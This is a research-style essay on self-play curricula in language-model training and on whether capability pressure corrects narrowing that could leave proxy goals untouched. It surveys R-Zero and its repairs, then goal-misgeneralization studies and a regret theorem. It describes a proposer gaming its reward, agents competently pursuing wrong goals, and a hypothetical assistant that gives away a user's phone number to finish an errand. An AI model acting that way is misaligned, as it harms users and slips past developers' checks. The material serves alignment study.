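# Whether the push for capability corrects narrow self-chosen training in AI systems

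## How a system that sets its own tasks comes to train on a narrow range

Some AI systems write or choose the tasks they train on, and the range of those tasks tends to narrow during training. Developers have strong reasons to fix anything that limits such a system's scores. It is an open question whether that effort also corrects the narrowing or can leave in place a narrowing that changes what the system pursues.

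A *self-directed learner* is an AI system that generates or selects some or all of the tasks it trains on. Its *curriculum* is the changing set of those tasks. In ordinary training, engineers collect the tasks beforehand, and people write the problems and often the answers, which is slow and expensive. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that relying on human-written tasks may stop a system from ever exceeding human ability.

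AI systems can direct their own training to different degrees. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give a language model a single prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems, and the model then writes and solves its own questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model learns both to define coding tasks and to solve them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information, and *Tool-R0* (2026) applies it to agents that call software tools. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the other roles. People still limit the tasks in such systems by fixing the topic, the kinds of tool or the task format. Within those limits, the learner chooses which tasks to practise and how often, and its training narrows through these choices.

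*Capability pressure* is the incentive to raise *measured performance*, meaning the scores developers track during training and before release, such as benchmark accuracy, win rate or task reward. Developers face this pressure because they compare their methods by those scores. For example, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks for a four-billion-parameter model. The pressure also operates within training, because every update moves the system towards whatever has just earned more reward.

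### One round of training

Self-play training of language models uses a *proposer*, which writes tasks, and a *solver*, which attempts them. Some papers call the proposer a challenger or a questioner. In R-Zero, both start as copies of the same base model, and each trains in turn while the other stays fixed.

The proposer goes first. Its prompt asks for a new competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The fixed solver answers each problem ten times. Nobody supplies a correct answer, so the most common of the ten stands in for one, and the share of answers that match it is the solver's agreement on that question, written *p*. The proposer then earns

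reward = 1 − 2 · |*p* − ½|

which comes to 1 when half the answers agree, 0.2 when nine in ten do, and 0 when they all do. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes in the model. It samples a small group of outputs, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and makes the better-than-average outputs more likely in future.

After a few steps, the roles switch. The proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, the solver again answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps only the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common answer. Questions with more matches are too easy to teach much, and those with fewer are too hard or, often, ambiguous. The solver then trains on the remaining questions, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for any other, and the improved solver becomes the fixed solver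 for the next round.

Agreement is only a stand-in for correctness. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers against those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as always correct. The answers matched 79% of the time in the first round and 63% by the third.

The reward is highest near 50% agreement because GRPO learns from differences between the rewards for a solver's answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, it has nothing to learn from. The variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% agreement, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 100%. Huang and colleagues connect this to a result on how much a solver still has to learn. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the current solver and the best one attainable is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/2β², where β is a constant of the training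 set-up. This bound is largest when *p* is one half.

The only property of a question that affects the bound is *p*. Two questions with 50% agreement count as equally instructive, even if the solver has practised one kind a thousand times and never met the other. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which applies the R-Zero loop to questions about images, makes the related criticism that the score measures how confused the solver is but not whether a problem would improve the skill the developers want, in that case tool use.

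### Why a narrow curriculum pays

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the R-Zero reward. The variant is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is half the original, and it drops to zero when *p* is outside 0.3 to 0.7, so the proposer gets no reward for a question that the filter would discard anyway.

Suppose the proposer has a familiar template, such as word problems about sharing out goods, and every question it writes from the template draws 50% agreement and gets a reward of 0.5. Suppose it could also write about an unfamiliar topic, where it is less reliable at hitting 50%, so that half its questions draw 50% agreement and half draw 90%. Questions at 90% get no reward, so the average reward for the unfamiliar topic is 0.25, half that of the template.

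GRPO acts directly on that difference. For example, a group might contain two questions from the template, which each earn a reward of 0.5, and two from the unfamiliar topic, which earn 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.375. GRPO divides each question's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, about 0.217, so the three successful questions get +0.58 each and the failure gets −1.73. The total is about +1.15 for the template and −1.15 for the unfamiliar topic. (This is a simplification, because real updates act on the probabilities of words rather than directly on topics.) The proposer then writes more questions from the template. Because it tries fewer on the unfamiliar topic, it gets less feedback about which of those work and improves more slowly there.

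How much the proposer gains from narrowing depends on how the reward is calculated. Under R-Zero's original formula, a question at 90% agreement still earns some reward. Chen and colleagues use an even flatter rule, in which the proposer earns 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. If a solver gives its usual answer nine times in ten, ten answers will all agree about 35% of the time, so such a question earns 0.65 on average. The same two sources of questions then compare as follows.

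| Reward rule | Question at 50% agreement | Question at 90% agreement | Template, average | Unfamiliar topic, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues, with band | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Huang and colleagues, R-Zero | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, ten answers | about 1 | 0.65 | about 1 | about 0.83 |

The template wins under all three rules because a proposer hits its target more reliably when it sets familiar kinds of tasks. The margin is much smaller under the flat rule.

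Narrowing may correct itself, because the solver trains on the template too. As the solver masters the template, its agreement rises from 50% towards 90% and the proposer's reward falls. *Dr. Zero* describes its own loop in these terms. Simple queries bring diminishing rewards as the solver improves, which pushes the proposer towards more complex ones.

Dineen and colleagues suggest why that may fail in language when it works in games. In Go, the rules guarantee that a hard position is hard for strategic reasons, and an opponent can stay challenging only by getting better. Questions in ordinary prose have no such guarantee. A proposer can find wording that reliably provokes errors or disagreement, perhaps because the question is vague, and collect the reward without posing anything demanding. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits their observation that the proposer settled on a small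 set of templates.

### Why a penalty on repeated wording does not stop it

R-Zero is designed to discourage repetition. Within each training batch, it groups questions whose wording overlaps heavily, using BLEU, a machine-translation score for shared words and phrases. It then subtracts the group's share of the batch from each question's reward. This penalty helps somewhat. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average mathematics score of their four-billion-parameter model fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

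In the example above, R-Zero's formula gives the template 1.0 and the unfamiliar topic 0.6, then subtracts a penalty equal to the share of the batch filled by similar-looking questions. If the template's questions all look alike, the penalty erases their lead once they fill about 40% of the batch. But if the proposer words the template in ten different ways, each filling 4% of the batch, every question loses only 0.04. The template still fills 40% of the batch, and its questions score 0.96 against 0.6 for the unfamiliar topic.

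Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe this kind of disguise. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and a puzzle about cars and wheels can be solved by the same short procedure, but BLEU misses the similarity because it compares wording, and the two share few words. They also note that the penalty covers only the current batch, so a proposer can return to a question that earned a high reward in an earlier round without being penalized. During R-Zero's training, they saw the penalty fall steadily while repetition rose, both within rounds and from one round to the next.

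Dineen and colleagues ran the loop for five rounds with the penalty in place and found that the proposer had settled into its narrow range by the second. A measure of overlapping wording stayed flat throughout, so it did not detect the narrowing. Their samples from the fifth round include a question about trays of cookies and another about rows of apple trees. The settings and wording differ, but both questions require little more than multiplying and dividing small numbers.

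### Tasks, outputs and goals

"Narrowing" can mean a fall in the range of a learner's tasks, its outputs, or the goals that can be distinguished using its experience. These are easy to confuse, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

*Curriculum narrowing* means that the curriculum exercises a narrower range of distinct tasks or skills as training goes on. The cookies and apple trees are an example.

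A model's outputs can narrow even when its tasks stay the same. Dineen and colleagues show this in a side experiment with no proposer. They trained a model on GSM8K, a fixed collection of grade-school word problems, and tracked its entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Over the first 100 steps the entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10, as the model came to answer the problems in far fewer ways. In a self-play loop, the proposer's outputs are the solver's tasks, so if the proposer's outputs narrow, the solver trains on a narrower range of tasks.

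Suppose an assistant runs errands online. Its user wants a birthday cake delivered on Saturday and has told the assistant never to give out her phone number, but the only bakery with a free slot requires one. The assistant can finish the errand only by handing the number over, whereas respecting her wishes means stopping to ask. On almost every other errand, an assistant bent on finishing errands and one that cares what the user wants would behave alike, so only errands like the cake let training favour one goal over the other. If the assistant then chooses its own practice errands and never again picks one with such a conflict, nothing in its later training distinguishes the two goals.

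*Value-relevant narrowing* is curriculum narrowing that removes situations in which an intended goal and an unintended one call for different behaviour. The share of tasks removed is a poor measure of it. If the two goals conflict in 20 of 1,000 errands, a curriculum that loses only those 20 keeps 98% of its tasks but none that distinguish the goals. A curriculum that instead loses 300 travel errands, none of which contains a conflict, has narrowed far more without any value-relevant narrowing.

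Losing the conflicts removes the part of training that would have penalised a bad goal, but does not by itself give the assistant one. Whether the assistant's goal then drifts is an empirical question. R-Zero's self-play curriculum consists of mathematics problems, in which no user has wishes to respect, so its narrowing is evidence that curricula shrink but only indirect evidence about values. Agents that search or call tools are closer to the errands, because their tasks involve actions that somebody might not want.

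### The two positions

Researchers who build self-play systems mostly treat narrowing as a limit on capability. Dineen and colleagues describe the harm as a collapsed curriculum that "teaches the solver little, stalling the loop". Li and colleagues describe a solver that meets too few reasoning skills and whose early gains do not last. Huang and colleagues, whose models eventually got worse with further rounds, call the decline a limitation of the framework and a subject for future work. In all three papers the symptom is a benchmark score that levels off or drops, and two of them propose a remedy. The general claim is that a narrowed curriculum limits what a system can do, that the limit shows up in scores developers already watch, and that developers who want a better system will therefore find the cause and fix it. This claim is inferred from the researchers' practice more than argued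 for in the papers. Someone can hold this view and still think narrowing is harmful.

The opposing position concerns values, and few authors have stated it in this form. On this view, a plateau in capability will attract attention, but training can lose situations like the birthday cake while accuracy and reward stay high, because such situations may make up a tiny share of the curriculum and contribute almost nothing to the scores. The system can then come to pursue something its developers did not intend, with nothing in the measurements to prompt anyone to look. Capability pressure would repair the curriculum only until the scores recover, which might or might not bring the lost situations back.

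A result on accuracy shows that the measurement half of this worry is at least possible. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written itself, and gradually loosened the filter that keeps faulty programs out of training. Accuracy on the trained task was 0.651 when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but 0.004 when it let through 40%. At 40%, the model's average over a mixed set of tests was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only that average would have seen a small gain and missed the failure. But this was a failure of accuracy, and a narrower test of the same ability was enough to expose it. The values position depends on a stronger claim, that what a system pursues can change in a way the capability tests in use would miss however finely developers divided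 them.

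## The case that narrowing is a capability ceiling that developers find and fix

The capability view depends on a chain of steps: the solver learns little from a narrow curriculum and stalls, the stall shows in its scores, developers look for the cause, and their fix widens the curriculum again. If every step holds, the push for capability corrects narrowing without anyone having to think about values.

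Researchers have tested most of these steps. Between February and October 2026, they published at least eight papers on why self-play training stalls or how to keep it going. Most built on R-Zero or compared their results with it.

### What a narrow curriculum teaches

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, mapped how much of mathematics R-Zero's questions cover. Mishra ran about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, through an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then divided the problems into 128 regions. Each new question goes to the region with the nearest centre. The regions often, but not always, match familiar topics such as number theory or probability.

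Before any training, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote questions in 89 of the 128 regions. After R-Zero training, it wrote questions in 65, and the share of questions in the ten busiest regions rose from 61.2% to 79.5%. One region held 951 questions, nearly fifty times the average, and almost all of them were variations on one problem about when one polynomial is divisible by another.

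Such a curriculum does not necessarily teach less. In a self-play loop, the solver's score also depends on how reliable the answers are and how well the proposer and solver match. To remove those influences, Dineen and colleagues took the questions that several eight-billion-parameter proposers wrote in the fifth round, some from an ordinary R-Zero loop and some from a loop with vocabulary dropout, their own remedy for narrowing. They had GPT-5-mini solve every question independently and kept only those where its answer matched the stored one, between 20% and 31% of each set. They then trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on each filtered set.

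The fresh model averaged 30.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 38.2% after training on R-Zero's questions, and 41.3% after training on the more varied ones. Variety helped even when the answers were sound. But the narrower questions still raised the average by 8.1 points, nearly three-quarters of the 11.2-point gain from the varied ones. The comparison is rather noisy. On AIME, a contest with thirty problems a year, the difference between a score of 3.3% and one of 6.7% is a single problem.

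### How the stall shows

R-Zero's scores later fall, which developers are more likely to notice than a three-point shortfall. In the runs by Li, He and colleagues, the four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.58. The eight-billion-parameter model's average fell from 54.7 to 53.1.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The average score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and ended at 34.60, which is 11.57 points below the untrained model in their tests. Any developer who ran a benchmark would notice this drop.

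Performance can also plateau without declining. In experiments with Python programs, the strictest filter Pu and colleagues used admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With this filter, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it revisited stored programs, and then hardly at all. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the proposer's limited capacity to produce new problems, and suggest redesigning the curriculum or adding tasks from outside.

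The pace of the work shows the incentive to look for a cause. R-Zero appeared in August 2025, with the decline already listed as a limitation. Li, He and colleagues published a diagnosis and a remedy the following February, Mishra did so in March, and Dineen and colleagues in April. The remedies can require very little extra computation. Mishra's adds 2.4 minutes to a 145-minute round of training, and vocabulary dropout adds no computation.

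### Repairs that widen the curriculum

R-Diverse, the method of Li, He and colleagues, is designed to catch both kinds of repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses, reworded templates and questions reused from earlier rounds. A coding model rewrites each question as a short Python function, with *x* and *y* in place of apples or cookies, and an embedding model compares the functions. The puzzle about chickens and rabbits and the puzzle about cars and wheels now look nearly alike. The system also keeps a memory of the questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds. A new question loses reward according to

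penalty = ½ · max(0, *closest* − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, *average* − 0.25)

where *closest* is its similarity to the nearest question in memory and *average* is its mean similarity to all of them. Suppose a reworded template scores 0.9 on the first and 0.45 on the second. It loses 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, when the most it could have earned for difficulty is 0.5. A question that scores 0.55 and 0.2 loses only 0.025.

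With these changes, the four-billion-parameter model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.59, against 49.07 for R-Zero. It reached only 49.62 without the memory penalty and 50.50 without the comparison of solution procedures. The questions became harder even with the added variety, as the first-round solver answered 55% of the first round's questions correctly but only 41% of the fifth round's.

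The curriculum widened too, though less than one might expect from the scores. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell only from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse, the repaired loop.

Mishra's remedy, Prism, pays the proposer to visit neglected parts of the 128-region map. It keeps a running count of the questions in each region, in which recent ones weigh more, and carries the count over from one round to the next. The reward is

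reward = *g* · (1 + 5 · e^(−*n*/*m*))

where *n* is the count for the question's region, *m* is the average count over all regions, and *g* measures whether the difficulty is right. It is 1 when three-quarters of the solver's answers agree, and 0 when fewer than half or more than nine-tenths do.

Prism's bonus can reverse the advantage that a familiar template has under R-Zero's reward. A question of ideal difficulty receives about 1.03 in a region with five times the average count, but 6 in an empty region. An unfamiliar topic therefore averages 3 even if half its questions miss the ideal difficulty and receive nothing. The bonus shrinks as the region fills up, so the reward then favors moving to other topics.

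Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 regions, and its solver beat R-Zero's on all seven benchmarks, by between 1 and 4 points. Both results warrant caution. Mishra reports re-running R-Zero under identical conditions, but five of the seven R-Zero scores match those of Li, He and colleagues to two decimal places, so the two systems may not have been compared under the same conditions. The coverage count uses the same map as the reward, so training on that reward should raise the count even if the questions don't differ in ways that matter to a solver. Mishra accepts that an independent measure would be stronger.

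Dineen and colleagues restrict the proposer's language without changing the reward. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens (words and word pieces) and draws a new selection for every batch. Because the blocked tokens keep changing, the proposer cannot settle into a template that relies on particular words. They also tried making the proposer's choice of words more random, but it then stopped producing enough valid questions to fill a batch.

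At eight billion parameters, ordinary R-Zero training raised the solver's average only from 38.9% to 39.4%, while blocking 25% of tokens raised it to 43.8%. At four billion, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. That one-point gain came entirely from AMC, a school mathematics competition, and the average of the other five benchmarks fell by about half a point.

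Lee, Nam and colleagues presented *OCNR* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method defines novelty relative to the solver. A detector uses the solver's internal representations to learn to recognise problems like those the solver has already trained on, and the proposer loses reward for any problem the detector recognises. The paper reports continued improvement in mathematics and coding over many more rounds.

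R-Quest, the method of Li, Huang and colleagues, checks questions for validity as well as novelty. The solver first learns to recognise questions that are missing a condition or contradict themselves, and the proposer loses reward when most of the solver's attempts reject a question for either reason. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each remaining question with eight others from the batch, and a single match in type cancels the reward. If one type makes up 10% of the batch, a question of that type has about a 43% chance of keeping its reward. At 30%, the chance drops to about 6%. R-Quest's average score was still rising slightly at the end of ten rounds, when it reached 51.92.

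The table gives mathematics averages for the methods with published scores. The studies use different benchmarks and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The Prism row shows the average of Mishra's seven benchmark scores.

| Remedy | Parameters | Untrained | R-Zero | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | 42.58 | 49.07 | 52.59 |
| R-Diverse | 8 billion | 49.18 | 54.69 | 56.46 |
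| Prism | 4 billion | 40.3 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% | 4 billion | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% | 4 billion | 30.1 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% | 8 billion | 38.9 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| R-Quest, best of five rounds | 4 billion | 46.17 | 49.10 | 51.64 |

Some of these gains shrink when another team measures them. Li, Huang and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods and found that R-Diverse led R-Zero by 0.72 points on a four-billion-parameter model, where Li, He and colleagues had reported 3.52. *OCNR* led R-Zero by 0.47 points on that model but fell slightly behind it on a three-billion-parameter model. The re-run compares each method at its best round, so it does not show whether R-Diverse and *OCNR* prevent the later decline, which was their main purpose. Li, Huang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were proposing their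 own method.

Work on the problem continues. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a separate model records why the solver keeps failing, and the training loop aims some new questions at those causes. With this guidance, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3% in mathematics, 4.5 points above R-Zero. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions on which several different solvers disagree, because a single model can become confident in a wrong answer and have no way to detect the error.

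### Repetition is only part of the cause

This argument depends on developers tracing a stall to a narrow curriculum when they investigate it. Li, Huang and colleagues found that invalid questions mattered more. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, inspect 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. It classified 76.5% as valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.64% of the questions that R-Zero's filter kept for training in the fifth round were valid, probably because flawed questions divide the solver's answers much as hard ones do.

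To test whether this harmed the solver, they trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version included 507 invalid questions. In the repaired version, GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed those questions, keeping their topic and, as far as possible, their difficulty. The model averaged 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired one.

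They then switched off R-Quest's two checks one at a time. Without the novelty check, the solver's average peaked at 51.02, declined mildly over ten rounds and stayed above the untrained model's. Without the validity check, it peaked at 50.27 and later collapsed. Repetition did lower the solver's performance somewhat, but a developer who fixed only the invalid questions would have recovered most of the loss.

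Pu and colleagues reached a similar result with programs. Their solver started at an accuracy of about 0.14. With the filter that rejects faulty programs, it reached between 0.67 and 0.71 under each of the three reward schemes they tried. Without the filter, accuracy ended below 0.01 under all four schemes tried. Basing the proposer's reward on the true outputs might be expected to help, but it sped up the collapse when the solver was learning from its own agreement without the filter. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver could more quickly come to agree with itself whether or not its answers were correct.

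Wrong answers seem to have affected the study of vocabulary dropout too. One proposer generated a problem in which John has 50 dollars and buys an ice cream for 10, and it gave the amount left as 50. All ten of the solver's attempts gave 40. Dineen and colleagues report that questions like this earned the maximum reward, because no attempt matched the proposer's answer. Under the formula they print, ten identical answers would earn nothing, so the reward they used seems to have depended on the proposer's own answer. Either way, rewarding a proposer for wrong answers is a different problem from the proposer repeating itself.

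*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews further explanations for plateaus. Some researchers attribute them to a proposer that games its reward. Others find that this kind of training mainly strengthens lines of reasoning the original model could already produce. If so, a wider curriculum would raise the ceiling only a limited amount.

A developer can raise scores without widening the curriculum much, or at all. Dineen and colleagues tried two existing methods that keep a proposer's choice of words from becoming too predictable. With eight-billion-parameter models, these methods raised the solver's average score from 39.4% to 41.6% and 41.5%, about half the gain from vocabulary dropout. Yet the questions stayed within 2% of R-Zero's on every structural measure, such as length.

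Developers can also widen a curriculum so far that scores fall. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with sixteen others instead of eight, the five most common question types fell from 30.0% to 16.8% of the fourth round's questions, but the solver's scores were lower throughout. They suspect that the stricter check rejected harder versions of familiar problems along with the repeats. Similarly, raising the weight on Prism's rarity bonus from 5 to 8 lowered the score on a 500-problem benchmark from 81.02% to 78.80%, below R-Zero's 79.60%. A developer who tunes for scores will stop widening where the scores peak, which leaves out any questions that further widening would have added.

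### How late the warning comes

Narrowing can be well advanced before it shows up in the scores. Dineen and colleagues studied a proposer that settled into its templates between the first and second rounds. Over the same period, a measure they label "mean difficulty" rose from 0.50 to 0.86 at four billion parameters and from 0.71 to 0.92 at eight billion. Despite its label, the measure appears to be the solver's accuracy, because they compare it with the upper limit they set on solver accuracy and describe the loop as collapsing onto "trivially easy problems". A rise would therefore mean that the questions got easier. The proposer's entropy and an estimate of the number of distinct question types levelled off at the same time.

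The measure of overlap in wording missed this, and so did a measure that uses embeddings and is meant to capture meaning. The second measure counts a question as new if it lies far enough from every question in earlier rounds, and it also stayed flat. Li, Huang and colleagues show how badly wording can mislead. In a sample from R-Zero's fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of the questions, yet R-Zero's own check had split the largest type into 22 supposedly different groups.

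R-Zero's benchmark average kept rising until the third round in both teams' runs. If those runs are comparable with the ones Dineen and colleagues studied, a developer would have seen the average rise again in the round after the curriculum collapsed. Dineen and colleagues warn that a remedy applied after the first round may come too late.

The order of events still supports the capability view in one respect. Developers saw the stall before they knew its cause, while the usual measures of diversity showed no problem, and the falling scores were enough to prompt a search for it. That search has since produced better tools, such as Mishra's map and the comparison of solution procedures in R-Diverse, which can detect narrowing directly.

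Pu and colleagues also found a measure that changes before benchmark scores do. When they let 5% of faulty programs through the filter, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. Accuracy on separate test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. But measuring that gap requires knowing the right answers, and many tasks have no equivalent of a Python interpreter to supply them.

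*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) deals with those other tasks, where nothing outside the model can check an answer. It warns that a proposer will favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. Without a measure of success, it is also difficult to tell which tasks are hard for the solver. Researchers went looking for R-Zero's fault because they saw its performance collapse, and they could see that because mathematics has benchmarks with known answers. In an open-ended domain, the same narrowing might not lower any score.

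A model's scores can even rise while it gets worse in other ways. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a 2024 finding of "self-improvement reversal", in which a model gets better at answering on its first attempt, but its outputs become less varied and it does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Game-playing systems with very high win rates have also turned out to have serious weaknesses.

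### What the scores cover

Whether developers notice a loss depends on which tests they run. Dineen and colleagues also tested their eight-billion-parameter solver, trained with vocabulary dropout, outside mathematics. It beat R-Zero's solver by about 10 points on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and by 5 on medical exam questions. But on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 64.6%, against 69.1% for R-Zero's solver and 66.1% for the untrained model. A developer who tested only mathematics would have adopted the remedy without seeing this loss.

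The benchmarks in all these studies cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and reasoning. None tests what a model pursues, or even safety behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. Li, He and colleagues list academic cheating, misleading content and energy use as possible harms of R-Diverse, but not a change in the model's goals.

The capability view has good support for skills that developers test. Several groups noticed the same decline, and at least some of their remedies restored both the scores and part of the lost range. Extending the argument to values requires assuming either that the situations that shape values return along with the missing skills, or that good values themselves raise scores. The first assumption may not hold. Prism's map, for example, covers only the kinds of problem found in a collection of competition mathematics. It has no region for errands in which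 finishing the task conflicts with the user's wishes, so its bonus cannot lead a proposer back to them.

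## The case that value-relevant narrowing persists because it costs nothing measured

The values view depends on the claim that a system can score well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. The clearest demonstrations come from simple video games.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play the game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

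Moving right is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations that training did not cover well. The agent could still get past obstacles, and the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, moving right also led to the coin.

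CoinRun generates its levels at random, but practising on many layouts did not prevent the failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin. Those levels were *distinguishing situations*, in which an agent pursuing the proxy goal does clearly worse at the intended one. Varied training can therefore fail to teach the intended goal if it lacks such situations, and adding a small number of them can help a lot.

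The agent's own reward predictions would not have exposed the problem. Besides the part that chose actions, the system had a "critic", which learned to predict future reward and guided the training. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference when a coin was present.

In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that focused on finding keys did well. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the trained agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to seek keys partly because it came across them more often than it received rewards.

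They give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Capability pressure encourages developers to meet the first condition. If they widen a curriculum enough to restore skills but leave out the situations that distinguish the proxy from the goal, the second condition can still hold. This application to curriculum repair is an inference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan. If such an agent has a biased model of what is rewarding, a better model of how the world works lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

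Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the failure does not depend on reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model's role was to ask for their values and then answer. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked for the value of 6 before answering. The samples were consistent both with asking for missing information and with always asking at least one question.

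Their experiment with trees comes closest to self-directed learning, because the agent's behaviour changed the situations it learned from. The agent received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cleared most of its environments of trees and received almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce.

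Proponents of the capability view can cite this recovery as support, because the bad goal lowered the reward and further training corrected it. But the reward fell only because the agent needed trees to earn any. An assistant that gives away a phone number to finish an errand may lose no reward. Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which trees could not grow back once they were all gone. The agent still cut down every tree, which left it nothing to learn from.

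### How rare is too rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about when training can fail to correct a proxy goal. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns a return between 0 and 1 in each situation. Its *regret* is the gap between that return and the best return achievable there.

A situation does not distinguish two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It distinguishes them by an amount *C* if some policy that is best for the proxy has a regret greater than *C* under the intended goal. The theorem uses three further quantities:

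- α is the share of distinguishing situations in training.
- β is their share in deployment, when people use the system, and is larger than α.
- ε is the tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average return a policy can fall and still count as approximately optimal.

If α is no larger than ε, then by Theorem 1 at least one policy is approximately optimal in training and pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. That policy's deployment return under the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

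The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy everywhere, and wherever the goals come apart it does so in a way that serves the intended goal badly. In the other situations it loses nothing, by definition. In a distinguishing situation it can lose at most 1, because returns run from 0 to 1. So

average loss in training ≤ α · 1 ≤ ε

average loss in deployment > β · *C*

Suppose that 10 of the online errand assistant's 1,000 practice errands contain a conflict like the one over the birthday cake. An errand done properly earns 1 and a mishandled one earns 0. An assistant that always respects the user's wishes averages 1.00. One that aims only to finish errands mishandles all ten conflicts and averages 0.99. With a tolerance of 1%, either assistant passes training.

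Suppose the assistant is then deployed in a marketplace where 90% of sellers demand details that users have told it to withhold. The considerate assistant still averages 1.00, while the other handles one errand in ten properly and averages 0.10.

The theorem's tolerance accounts for real training stopping short of a perfect policy. Developers also have a tolerance, which is the size of difference they would ignore. A one-point difference is easy to ignore when two teams' measurements of R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero differed by nearly three points.

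The share of distinguishing situations that training needs varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 1% in one kind of maze and about 10% in two others. They also proved that training designed to seek out the situations with the highest regret would avoid the failure if it worked perfectly.

### A share that shrinks

The theorem assumes a fixed mix of training situations, but a self-directed learner changes its mix as it trains. The following extension is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose conflicts make up 8% of the assistant's practice errands at the start, and their share halves each round because other errands earn the proposer more reward. The table shows the average practice score of an assistant whose only goal is to finish errands.

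| Point in training | Share of errands with a conflict (α) | Average practice score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 0.92 |
| After round 1 | 4% | 0.96 |
| After round 2 | 2% | 0.98 |
| After round 3 | 1% | 0.99 |
| After round 4 | 0.5% | 0.995 |

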